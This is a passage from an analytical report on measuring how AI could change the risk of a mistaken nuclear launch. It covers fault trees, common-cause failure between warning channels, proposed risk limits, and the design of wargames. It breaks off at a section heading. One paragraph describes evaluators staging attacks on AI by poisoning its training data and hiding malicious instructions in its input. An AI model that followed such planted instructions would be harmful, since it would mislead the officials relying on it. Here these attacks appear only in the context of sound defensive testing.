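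To find the rate of the top event, the analyst multiplies the inputs at each AND gate and, if they are small, adds them at each OR gate. In an invented example, two sensors falsely agree on an attack twice a year, officers take one in 100 of these alarms to the president, and the president launches in response to one in ten of those. The expected rate of mistaken launches is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year. If another path adds 0.001, the total is 0.003. If mistaken launches occur at random at a constant rate *x* (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*xt*), which here is about 0.3 percent in one year and 14 percent in fifty.

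Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the events before it. The one-in-ten figure, for example, has to apply to a president whose officers have just reported an attack. AI can change these conditional probabilities without changing how often any single component fails.

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each input with a range and specify how likely each part of the range is. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the rate of the top event, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty about the inputs affects the calculated rate. The simulation does not test whether the tree itself is right, because a branch that the analyst forgot is missing from every run.

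### An estimate for the United States and Russia

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applies this method to the risk that the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. It excludes deliberate first strikes and unauthorised launches.

Their tree follows the American warning conferences. A signal from one sensor leads to a missile display conference. If a second kind of sensor corroborates it, officers call a threat assessment conference. If their confidence is high, they call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. Each year from 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences and either two or no threat assessment conferences. No American false alarm is known to have reached the final stage. A Russian false alarm did in 1995, when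 leaders considered how to respond to a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from a US submarine.

In the model, a false alarm from two kinds of sensor can reach leaders at any time. During a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor can also reach them if officers fail to explain it before the time to decide runs out. A terrorist nuclear explosion that resembles an attack by the other country is another possible cause, but it adds little to the total risk.

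Barrett and colleagues assumed that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution. The share of alarms still unexplained after a decision time *w* is then e^(−*w/y*), where *y* is the average time needed. With their central value of 3.5 minutes for *y*, officers would fail to explain only 0.3 percent of alarms within 20 minutes, but 42 percent within 3 minutes. If AI software that detects faulty sensors halved the average time, the share still unexplained after 3 minutes would fall from 42 to 18 percent.

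Over 10,000 runs, the estimated chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year had a mean of 2 percent and a median of 0.9 percent. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. If leaders never believe a warning outside a crisis, the mean falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The inputs about leaders' behavior have the least support. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, the Norwegian rocket was the only case that could be used to estimate the chance of a launch after a convincing false warning in calm times, and there was no case from a crisis. They therefore used a Bayesian formula that starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusts for the cases on record. The average launch probability is one in three for calm times, given one peaceful outcome, and one in two for a crisis, given no cases. These figures are based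 mostly on the starting assumption and very little on evidence of how presidents behave.

The model contains no AI, and its alarm data are more than 40 years old. But it does include the factors AI would affect, namely the number of false alarms, the time needed to explain them, the share that officers pass on, and the leader's response. Barrett and colleagues sampled most of their inputs independently of one another, whereas an AI program shared by several parts of the warning system could shift several inputs at once.

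### When two warning channels share a fault

The figures in this example are invented. A satellite channel and a radar channel each have a 0.001 probability of falsely indicating an attack on a given day. If their errors are independent, the probability that both do so on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Suppose both channels now use AI trained on the same simulated attacks, and 10 percent of each channel's errors come from a fault in that training that makes both err at once. The shared fault causes an error with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The other errors, with probability 0.0009 in each channel, coincide by chance with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081. The two channels therefore err together with probability 0.00010081, or about one day in 10,000. False agreement is now about a hundred times more likely, even though each channel errs as often as before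 and would pass the same test.

Greater accuracy might not compensate for this. If AI cut each channel's error rate to a tenth but half of the remaining errors were shared, both channels would err together about one day in 20,000, still 50 times as often as the older, independent channels. A third channel with the same training fault would hardly help.

This calculation is called the "beta-factor" model. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineering software, describes it as the most basic model of common-cause failure. The model assumes that a common cause disables every component in a group, so analysts must decide which components belong together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil reactors, groups components that are likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI, analysts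 would also have to consider whether components share training data or an underlying model.

The commission's analysts most often look for such groups among redundant components in one system, for example the valves on a pair of backup pumps. A shared AI fault could instead affect both a warning program and an intelligence tool outside NC3, which may matter a great deal in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. If NORAD still used that rule, a mistaken intelligence assessment and one false sensor reading would be enough for such a warning.

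Nobody has published what proportion of errors in military warning software have a common cause. Kim and colleagues studied errors in language models, but they measured how often wrong answers matched, not how often errors had a common cause. Nuclear Regulatory Commission analysts have found that common-cause failure often accounts for much of the risk from a safety lapse at a reactor, so assuming that the proportion is zero for warning software would be unwise.

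### When fewer false alarms lead to less checking

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that more accurate warning software could reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms. A fault tree for mistaken launches includes only the benefit from fewer false alarms, and that benefit also depends on the operators. The following figures are invented.

| Situation (invented) | False alarms a year | Share operators reject | False alarms passed on a year |
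|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 99% | 1 |
| AI, same operators' rejection rate | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |
| AI, less rejection | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| AI, still less rejection | 10 | 80% | 2 |

A tenfold cut in false alarms reduces the risk tenfold only if operators still reject 99 percent of them. If they reject only 90 percent, the risk is the same as before AI, because they let through one false alarm in 10 instead of one in 100. If they reject 80 percent, the risk is double what it was. Testing the software alone would show a tenfold improvement in all three cases.

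Automation bias is one reason why operators might reject a smaller share of false alarms. Their rejection rate could also fall without any change in their judgment. Suppose that before AI, 99 of 100 false alarms were easy to recognise and one was convincing. If the software removes 90 of the easy ones, the convincing alarm is among the ten that remain. The operators pass it on as before, so their rejection rate falls from 99 to 90 percent while the risk stays the same. To find out whether such a filter helps, evaluators would have to test it on the alarms that had fooled people, which are few.

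Barrett and colleagues found a partial offset in their own model, with a different cause. When they lowered the rate of false alarms, the risk fell by a smaller proportion. Fewer past alarms meant less evidence that officers would dismiss the next one, so the Bayesian formula gave a higher probability that officers would pass it on.

Operators are probably least likely to reject an alarm when a shared fault has made the channels agree, so applying the 99 percent rejection rate from routine alarms to these cases would understate the risk.

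### Timing, feedback and the flow of information

A fault tree lists the events that must coincide, but it does not represent time, and events near the top cannot affect those lower down. Barrett and colleagues treat the probability of a crisis as an input to their model, so a false alarm in the model cannot start a crisis or make one worse. Simulations can include such effects.

In an agent-based model, a programmer writes rules for each actor and simulates how the actors interact over time. These "agents" can be sensors, officers or governments, and need not be AI. A network model represents events or systems as connected points, so that an analyst can trace the routes from a starting point to an outcome. An analyst could use both to study the invented crisis between Orvia and Kelmark, in which the president joined the conference four minutes before ground radar could confirm the warning.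 The analyst might simulate the crisis a thousand times, varying when the conference starts, and count how often the president decides before the radar data arrive. If every simulated message recorded its source, the analyst could also count how many of the "three separate signs" depended on the same summary or training data.

Feedback is harder to see without a simulation. Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that Orvia's forecasting program raises its estimate of an attack and Orvia disperses its launchers. Kelmark's software treats the dispersal as a sign of war and raises its own estimate. Kelmark then raises its alert level, which Orvia's program counts as new evidence. If each program adds half of the other's increase to its own estimate, an initial rise of 10 percentage points in Orvia levels off at about 13. If each adds more than the other's full increase, the estimates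 keep climbing until a person intervenes or they reach certainty, even without a new hostile act. Whether the estimates level off depends on the strength of the two countries' responses multiplied together, which neither country can measure by testing only its own software.

The rules are hard to justify. The National Academies caution that the rules in agent-based models may change over time, and that the statistics to test how well a model fits are seldom available. Network models become harder to use as the number of options grows. A simulation of this kind can show that a dangerous loop is possible and which change would break it, but estimating how often the loop would occur requires measurements of how real officers and governments respond.

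### A maximum acceptable probability of launch

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that nuclear-armed states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, for example less than 1 in 10,000,000 per year. States could combine AI with other systems however they chose, as long as the overall risk stayed below the limit. Saltini and Pan argue that promising to keep a human in the loop gives a false sense of security because it does not guarantee any level of safety. They also argue that rules about particular technologies soon become outdated.

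Saltini and Pan take the approach from the regulation of civil reactors. American regulators used to prescribe specific safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. A 1975 study of reactor safety introduced fault trees and event trees, and regulators used them more widely after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set a benchmark that large releases of radioactive material should occur, on average, less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. The suggested limit for nuclear launches is ten times stricter, but Saltini and Pan do not derive it from an estimate of the harm a launch would do.

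To check a system against the limit, an analyst would start an event tree with an error such as a hallucinated threat in the warning data. Other systems might correct the error, operators might catch it by checking the source data, or both might miss it, leading to a recommendation to strike. The analyst would multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails, then add up the results for all initiating events. If the total exceeded the limit, the state would have to remove a risky use of AI or strengthen the safeguards.

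The limit is extremely hard to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hallucinated threat appears once a year, and that backup systems and operators each independently stop 99.9 percent of such errors. The chance of one getting past both would still be one in a million per year, which is ten times the limit. To meet the limit, leaders would have to refuse to act on at least nine in ten of the false threats that reached them, and at nine in ten this single type of error would use up the whole allowance.

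US and Russian forces may have been far above the limit even without AI. The median estimate by Barrett and colleagues is 90,000 times the proposed maximum, and the bottom of their 90 percent range is 2,000 times the maximum. The comparison is loose, because their estimate covers two countries and only mistaken responses to warnings. But if it is even roughly right, the existing system already exceeds the limit, so the limit cannot separate acceptable uses of AI from unacceptable ones. Saltini and Pan also suggest a broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear weapon use. That goal is easier to apply because it only requires comparing the system with and without the tool.

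### Testing AI before it enters the nuclear enterprise

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes a standard set of tests instead of a single number. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently produces false content, using data relevant to its intended use, some of which might be highly sensitive. They would have operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure to see whether they rely on it too much. They would also stage attacks on it, for instance by tampering with its training data or hiding malicious instructions in its input.

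The memo proposes that STRATCOM, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories and two Pentagon policy offices write the framework together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then carry it out. That office and DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees the modernisation of the arsenal and currently has no AI specialists among its members.

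These tests would provide some of the numbers that a fault tree needs, especially the rate at which tired operators reject false warnings. But the memo does not explain how to combine the results of different tests. It says American NC3 has more than 200 components. Even 200 components form 19,900 pairs, far too many to test one by one, so evaluators would need a map of the information flow to decide which combinations to examine. The proposed framework covers NC3 and stockpile maintenance, but many of Shanahan's concerns are about systems outside both.

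### Missing data, secrecy and unknown failures

The lack of nuclear wars to learn from is a bigger problem for the numerical limit than for the tests. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only annual probabilities above about 8 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000,000 would take about 30 million years without a launch. Wargames are also too few to show a risk that low. Reactor engineers cannot wait that long either, so they estimate the risk of an accident from the failures of valves and pumps. The tests in the memo would produce comparable data for software and operators, though not for a president who believes an attack is under way.

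Outsiders can't draw an accurate tree because secrecy keeps them from knowing which programs feed which briefings. Officials with access could do better, but there is little sign that they have. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), which drew on information gathered in classified meetings over seven months, found few US efforts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. STRATCOM had a tool for judging the risk that deterrence would fail, and analysts updated its assessments daily. But the tool was qualitative, and its official scope excluded inadvertent launches and the integration of AI. A RAND report also concluded that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

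Another problem with an international limit is that governments could not check one another's secret calculations. Saltini and Pan reply that rules about software would also be very hard to verify. That is a fair objection to such rules, but it gives a rival no more reason to believe a number from a secret model.

Unknown failure modes affect both proposals. Past causes of false alarms include wild animals, a faulty computer chip and training tapes loaded at the wrong time. An analyst drawing a tree beforehand could easily have missed the tapes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high, but say their estimate of the overall risk may still be too low because it leaves out some paths. Emergent behaviour among AI models is likely to make the problem worse.

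These gaps support Shanahan's doubt that any existing model captures the whole nuclear enterprise, at least when someone claims that the total risk is acceptably low. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but also insufficient, and thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against grave harm before there is proof of it. Partial models can still be useful, and Shanahan asks for assessments that map AI's possible influences "from most likely to most dangerous".

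A figure such as 1 in 10,000,000 can also suggest false precision because it looks like a measurement. Barrett and colleagues reported most results to one digit for this reason, and the top of their 90 percent range is 350 times the bottom. Their median is close to Hellman's estimate that deterrence has about a 1 percent chance of failing each year. However, this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Hellman's figure covers all causes of nuclear war and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate partly from his work.

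Working without formal models also has drawbacks. As an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out, most risk assessments in nuclear arms control rely on intuition and experience, which can give highly variable results. With a fault tree, readers can at least see the assumptions and challenge them. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest risk they can achieve unacceptable. They would still consider the effort worthwhile, because it would show that promises of human control are not enough.

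### What an incomplete model can rank

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that relative risks may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute risks and easier to communicate. Barrett and colleagues used their model this way to compare two measures. One was to keep missile submarines so far from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. The other was to lower the alert level of nuclear forces half the time, without the adversary being able to tell when.

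| Measure | Median annual risk if leaders might believe a false warning at any time | Median annual risk if they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries do so | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries do so | 0.3% | 0.03% |

Moving the submarines reduces the risk more under both assumptions, even though the estimates differ by a factor of three or more. This result depends on the other country believing that the submarines have moved. It also depends on how much of the time the alert level is lowered, since lowering it for more than half the time would reduce the risk more than the version in the table does.

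In the example of the two warning channels, halving the errors that each channel makes independently would reduce false agreement by less than 1 percent, while halving the shared errors would reduce it by about half. If only 1 percent of errors were shared instead of 10 percent, the reductions would be about 7 and 46 percent, so reducing shared errors would still be much more effective. Reducing independent errors would be more effective only if less than about 0.15 percent of errors were shared. A ministry could therefore decide to train the two channels on different data without knowing the exact proportion of shared errors.

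Rankings like these hold only if the factors the model omits affect the options about equally. If a tree fixes the operators' rejection rate at 99 percent, an AI alarm filter would rank as an excellent safety measure. With a realistic rate, the same filter might bring no benefit or double the risk. The rejection rate is therefore one of the most valuable things to measure. Researchers can measure it by giving people false warnings and recording what they decide.

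## Testing AI effects in wargames with human players

To learn how often people reject false warnings, researchers have to study people, because equipment tests can't show this. When a group of leaders makes the decision, researchers usually use a wargame, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Unlike a test of a single operator, a wargame can include advisers who disagree, an adversary who reacts, and weeks of tension before the warning arrives.

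### What different games can measure

In a seminar game, experts talk through a crisis while a moderator develops the story. A tabletop exercise gives players roles and a written scenario in several rounds, often to find out what could go wrong with a plan or a technology. In an experimental wargame, researchers simplify the rules, play the game many times, and randomly vary chosen conditions to measure their effects.

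| Type of game | What stays fixed | What varies | What organisers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar game | The topic and the opening situation | The discussion, and usually the scenario from one game to the next | Notes on arguments and surprises |
| Tabletop exercise | Roles, scenario and order of events | Players' decisions, with new problems in each round | Decisions and discussion, often from only one or two sessions |
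| Experimental wargame | Scenario, rules and available information | One or more conditions, which researchers assign at random | The same decisions in every game, in a form they can count, and often surveys |

Only experimental wargames support claims about cause and effect. If teams are randomly assigned to play with or without an AI adviser, and those with one launch more often, the adviser is the likely reason. In *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Rautenbach (2025) recommends experimental wargames for studying AI in nuclear decisions. He says simpler rules allow dozens or even hundreds more playthroughs than a traditional military game.

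### Proud Prophet and its effect on US policy

Proud Prophet, the best-known nuclear wargame, was a traditional one. It began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days, spread over seven weeks. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a War Room article by Frank Jones for the US Army War College, describes a top-secret game with several hundred participants from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department. The economist Thomas Schelling led the umpires. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final decisions for the American side. Stand-ins represented them because Weinberger thought players would behave differently if they knew he was involved.

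The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, followed by an invasion of West Germany. When the invaders began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited strikes with nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side responded with similar strikes, and both sides then used larger weapons, first against ports and bridges and then against military bases. They explained their actions to each other over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger finally ordered the all-out response that NATO doctrine prescribed, and the simulated death toll reached half a billion.

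Rautenbach writes that the game helped turn US policy against the belief that leaders could keep a nuclear war within limits. That belief had been part of official policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced "protracted nuclear war", and two months later President Reagan approved a directive to develop the ability to sustain one.

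The evidence that Proud Prophet changed policy afterwards is much weaker. War Room relies mainly on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped create and run it. Bracken says Weinberger and Vessey abandoned many strategic concepts after playing, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. Both witnesses were well placed to know, but neither was independent of the game, and the Pentagon removed the findings from the report it declassified. Launch on warning also remained an American option, and the US government is still deliberately vague about it. The testimony supports the claim that the game changed the minds of two powerful officials, but to show that it changed policy, historians would need documents that trace a revision of the nuclear guidance to the game.

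The game is also weaker evidence about the Soviet Union than it may seem. Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them. War Room concludes from that side's massive retaliation that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the result shows only that they did not expect what other Americans thought Moscow would do.

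### An exercise that added AI in stages

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to Shanahan's concern about AI accumulating in nuclear command. It describes a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology in which AI researchers and policy specialists played national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. In the early rounds, players considered the first uses of AI in NC3 and an adversary's efforts to match them. Later rounds merged the resulting data into a single stream, fed it to a decision-support program, and staged attacks on the program, before the last round added targeting.

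Players trusted human sources more than AI, although Wehsener and colleagues did not measure by how much. Players argued that intelligence officers could explain their reasoning, and that leaders had learned how far to doubt officers but not algorithms. Several warned that people may also overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. Players feared tampered data most when policymakers depended on one system that combined several data streams. They worried that they would then distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

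The two professions also distrusted AI for different reasons. The researchers questioned whether the fictional systems were technically realistic. The policy specialists could not judge this and distrusted whatever they found hard to understand. Both groups asked for "explainable" AI, but the researchers meant technical methods for showing how a model works, while the policy specialists often meant an expert who could tell them how the model had reached its conclusion. In a real crisis, an official who was told that a system was explainable could misunderstand what that meant.

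Although the players distrusted the tools, they were willing to keep many of them running during the crisis, partly to collect better data on their reliability. They were fairly comfortable with a program for reducing casualties but divided over one that analysed the risk of escalation. A technical expert pointed out that it matters whether officials use an algorithm to suggest hypotheses, which people then have to verify, or to verify hypotheses. In the invented crisis, Orvia's forecasting program was first used to suggest hypotheses, but by the time the duty officer counted its forecast as one of three signs of attack, it was being used to verify them.

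The exercise introduced AI functions in a set order as the crisis grew worse, so it could not isolate the effect of any combination of them. A change in players' decisions in a late round might have come from the newest function, an earlier one, or the higher stakes. Rautenbach cites the exercise as a useful example of structured simulation but notes that it was not an experimental wargame.

### Distrust in one experiment, overtrust in another

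Two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel also found evidence of distrust. Participants used a close replica of a real AI targeting system, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The researchers expected to test fears of automation bias but found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion.

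Yet *Devil on the Shoulder*, a June 2026 conference paper, warns that AI decision support may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions on the use of force. In Tao's small experiment, people with a previously reliable AI adviser were far more likely to launch, which is consistent with that warning.

These findings may describe different situations. The Israeli participants decided whether to accept advice on a strike, and they grew more reluctant as the potential harm increased. A president who receives a recommendation to launch is in a similar position, with far more lives at stake. A warning officer decides only whether an attack appears to be under way. Confirming a false alarm may feel like caution, even though it brings a launch closer. Aversion to AI would be more reassuring if researchers also found it among people who validate warnings. Neither the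 Israeli study nor Tao's gave the same false output to players in both roles, so an experiment that did would be useful.

### Cyber weaknesses in nuclear command

The largest published game on nuclear command was about cyberattack, but its design would also suit a study of AI. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran it with 580 players in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and other sites, including some in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power, with roles such as head of state and minister of defence. In about three hours, teams wrote plans for two crises with an equally strong neighbour, which took over a disputed region in the milder crisis and, in the more severe one, invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

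The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a secret way to disable the neighbour's nuclear command. Others learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither.

| Condition | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
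|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Many players with a vulnerability said it made them more cautious, because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected vulnerability to cause fear and a rush to strike first. The exploit encouraged plans to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces by several means at once, such as a cyberattack combined with air strikes. Players seemed overconfident in the exploit, although the briefing described it and the vulnerability in almost the same uncertain terms.

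The researchers varied two conditions together, so the results also give an estimate of how the conditions interact. Nuclear use was 10 percentage points lower among teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability than among teams with only an exploit, whereas a vulnerability alone made no difference. With fewer than 30 teams per condition on average, those 10 points represent about three teams, which could easily be chance. The estimate of the interaction is also limited because a vulnerability could not reduce nuclear use below zero among teams without an exploit. The difference between teams with an exploit and teams without one is harder to attribute to chance.

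To protect their ability to retaliate, some teams with a vulnerability wrote plans that gave launch authority to lower-level commanders or proposed automating launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command, so a cyber intrusion could start a nuclear war. Counting the nuclear weapons used in the game would miss this risk, because the consequences would come in a later crisis. Researchers found it only because players had to describe their plans in their own words as well as choose from 16 listed actions.

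A later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that highly centralised processing and command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. An AI program that merges all of a country's warning data could become such a node. A game could give some players a rival with such a program and others a rival that keeps its sensors separate, then test whether the first group is more tempted to attack.

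### Knowing what AI the rival has

*Algorithmic Stability*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tested a different effect of AI. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience played the government of Green State, whose ally had a territorial dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had integrated AI into its national security system, while the other knew only that Purple had AI. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the designers had fixed in advance without telling the players.

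In the first of three rounds, players chose three of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then struck a naval base and an airfield belonging to Green's ally, and in the last round it attacked Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. Players chose military responses, selected which part of Purple's information network to target, and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

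Most comparisons showed no statistically significant difference between the groups, except in the last round, when players who did not know the extent of Purple's AI chose stronger conventional attacks. They hoped to "escalate to de-escalate", using a show of force to make up for missing intelligence. The other group preferred limited strikes that might let Purple's leaders and algorithms de-escalate.

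CSIS concludes that AI does not pose risks on its own and may be as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. The game cannot support such a broad conclusion. Purple had AI in both groups, so there was no comparison with a crisis without AI, and players read about AI but did not have to rely on its output. With only 29 players, a test could miss a substantial effect. The one positive result is also uncertain. CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If AI knowledge affected none of them, six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still produce at least one "significant" result about 26 percent of the time. Players also discussed the crisis within their group, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the answers.

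CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations, more kinds of player and a condition without AI. In the discussions, some players feared that an attack on Purple's communications would deprive its algorithms of new data and make their advice worse. This interaction is plausible, and a larger game could test it. Purple's leaders might be able to manage the attack or the algorithms alone, but the two together could leave them with a confident assessment based on old information.

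### Switching five AI functions on and off

A test of cumulative effects must vary several AI functions at once, and none of these studies did. Researchers could base such a test on the crisis between Orvia and Kelmark. Teams would play Orvia's leaders, and every game would include the fire at the missile base but no real launch. Researchers could switch each of five uses of AI on or off: classifying alarms, summarising intelligence, forecasting attacks, recommending responses to Orvia's leaders, and helping Kelmark find Orvia's missiles. When one was off, human staff would do the work at normal speed.

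Testing one AI function at a time would take six conditions, one with no AI and five with a single function on. The results would not show the combined effect of any of the ten possible pairs, because no team would face two functions together.

A full factorial design tests all 32 combinations of five functions that can each be on or off. A half-fraction tests only 16, such as those with none, two or four functions on. For any pair of functions, such as summaries and alarm classification, four of these 16 conditions have both on, four have neither, four have only the first and four have only the second. Researchers can therefore use the same games to compare all four possibilities for each of the ten pairs.

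The following results for one pair are invented.

| Alarm classification | Intelligence summaries | Teams that order a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 5% |
| Off | On | 7% |
| On | Off | 8% |
| On | On | 25% |

Tested separately, the two functions add 2 and 3 percentage points to the launch rate, which suggests that together they would raise it from 5 to 10 percent. The actual rate with both is 25 percent. The additional 15 points are the interaction effect, which separate tests would not have detected.

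Sixteen conditions are just enough to estimate the overall average, the separate effects of the five functions and their ten pairwise interactions. But in a half-fraction, the interaction between any two functions cannot be separated from the interaction among the other three, so the estimate for a pair is reliable only if interactions among three or more functions are negligible. That may well be false for nuclear warning, because the most worrying combination so far (a shared error, an officer who trusts the software, and too little time to check) may be dangerous only when all three conditions occur together.

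Researchers could deal with this by using the half-fraction to identify suspicious pairs, then running the remaining 16 combinations to separate the pairs from the larger interactions. They could also replace some of the AI functions with other conditions, such as a shorter decision time or several earlier rounds in which the software had been right. Whatever they varied, they would need to record launches and also whether anyone asked for the raw sensor data, how many independent signs of attack the players thought they had, and how many minutes remained when the president decided. Researchers could collect these additional measures from every game and use them to see how a combination was working, even if almost no game ended in a launch.

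### How many games are enough

In the invented example, running 20 games in each of the 16 conditions would make 320 games, with each of the four percentages based on 80. The 15-point interaction would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 13 points either way, so it would be barely distinguishable from zero. With 115 games, the number Schneider and colleagues ran, the margin would be about 22 points. The 320-game study would need about 1,600 people in teams of five, almost three times as many as theirs. It would also test ten pairs for interactions, so researchers would have to repeat any striking result to check that it wasn't due to chance.

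Small samples are an even bigger problem for estimating how often a crisis ends in nuclear war. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024) describes a game about a US-China war that ended in general nuclear war in 3 of 15 runs. That is 20 percent, but even if the runs were independent and realistic, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 4 to 48 percent.

The risk of a mistaken launch may be above zero even if none occurs in the games. If the true chance of a mistaken launch in each game is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest value of *p* compatible with seeing none, at 95 percent confidence, makes this expression equal 0.05 and is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small. In the milder crisis that Schneider and colleagues ran, none of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.6 percent.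 Three hundred games without a mistaken launch would show only that the rate is below about 1 percent.

Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million games. If each game lasted three hours and had five players, that would be 45 million player-hours, and researchers could not find enough experienced people. *Human vs. Machine*, a comparison of experts and language models in a simulated US–China crisis, had 107 national security experts. Researchers can run far more games with language models, but the results help only if the models' decisions match those people would make.

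The rate is also per game, so it has to be converted to an annual risk. If a crisis like the one in the game happened once a decade, 300 games without a launch would put an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the annual risk. That bound is still 10,000 times the maximum Saltini and Pan proposed, and it assumes that the players and the scenario represent real decision-makers and a real crisis.

Finding a common danger takes far fewer games. If a combination of AI functions leads to a mistaken launch in one game out of ten, 30 games have about a 96 percent chance of producing at least one. A few dozen games can therefore give officials a reason to stop and investigate, but even thousands without a launch cannot show that a system is safe enough. Games can also provide a risk model with estimates of how often common events occur. If players rejected false warnings in 90 percent of 300 games,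 the margin of error would be between 3 and 4 percentage points. A fault tree could combine that figure with the alarm rate from software tests.

### Whether players behave like leaders

Players know that nobody will die, and most have never advised a president. In the game by Schneider and colleagues, 56 percent of players had at least 15 years of professional experience, but only 16 percent described themselves as nuclear experts. Kahn and colleagues argue that West Point cadets can stand in for officers because the army draws many of its future leaders from the academy. But the cadets were taking an introductory course, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, which suggests that the choice of players can greatly change the result.

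Rautenbach argues that people behave more like their real counterparts in wargames than in surveys or interviews, because games immerse them in a competition where choices have consequences. Schneider and colleagues cite Schelling's recollection that participants came to see a game as real or as something that could be real. Their own players took the roles seriously enough that one team overruled and "impeached" its head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. This immersion makes careless answers less likely, but it does not show that a president would make the same choice. Researchers also cannot check the results against actual nuclear wars.

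A wargame may correctly show which conditions make a launch more likely even if its players launch more or less often than real leaders would. If players were half as willing as leaders to launch under every condition, a dangerous combination of AI tools would still lead to more launches than the other conditions. The comparison fails if AI affects players and leaders differently, for example because experienced officers know from training when to doubt a warning program. Researchers can test for that by running the same game with students, serving officers and former officials, and checking whether the tools have a similar effect on all three groups. Schneider and colleagues recommend studying the role of expertise in more detail for a similar reason.

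A game can be useful even when its launch rates cannot be applied to real leaders. Schneider and colleagues point out that written plans, facilitators' notes and transcripts help explain players' decisions. The plans to automate retaliation were valuable regardless of how many teams wrote them, because they revealed a route to accidental war that researchers could then look for in real policy.

### How designers shape the outcome

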